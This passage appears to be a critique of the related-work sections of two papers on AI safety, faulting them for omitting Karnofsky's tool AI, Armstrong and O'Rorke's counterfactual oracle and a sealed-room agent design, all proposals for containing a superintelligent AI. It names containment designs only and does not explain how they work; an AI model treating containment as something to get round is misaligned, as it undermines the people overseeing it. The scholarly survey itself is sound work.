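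Karnofsky's tool AI and Gwern's reply to it are missing from both the 2023 and the 2026 lists. The omission makes sense in 2023, because Tegmark and Omohundro were not proposing a system that only answers questions. But they also left out Fetzer and De Millo, whose objections apply directly to their plan. They cite several LessWrong posts, so informal publication can't be why they left out a forum post.

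The gaps in the 2026 list matter more. Bengio and colleagues cite three papers to support their claim that earlier research tried to contain a finished superintelligence. They say one of these, a 2017 guide to containing AI by James Babcock and colleagues, inspired their use of counterfactuals. They don't cite Armstrong and O'Rorke's 2017 counterfactual oracle. They also omit the two designs that fit their claim worst, Karnofsky's tool and the sealed-room agent proposed by their co-author Cohen.
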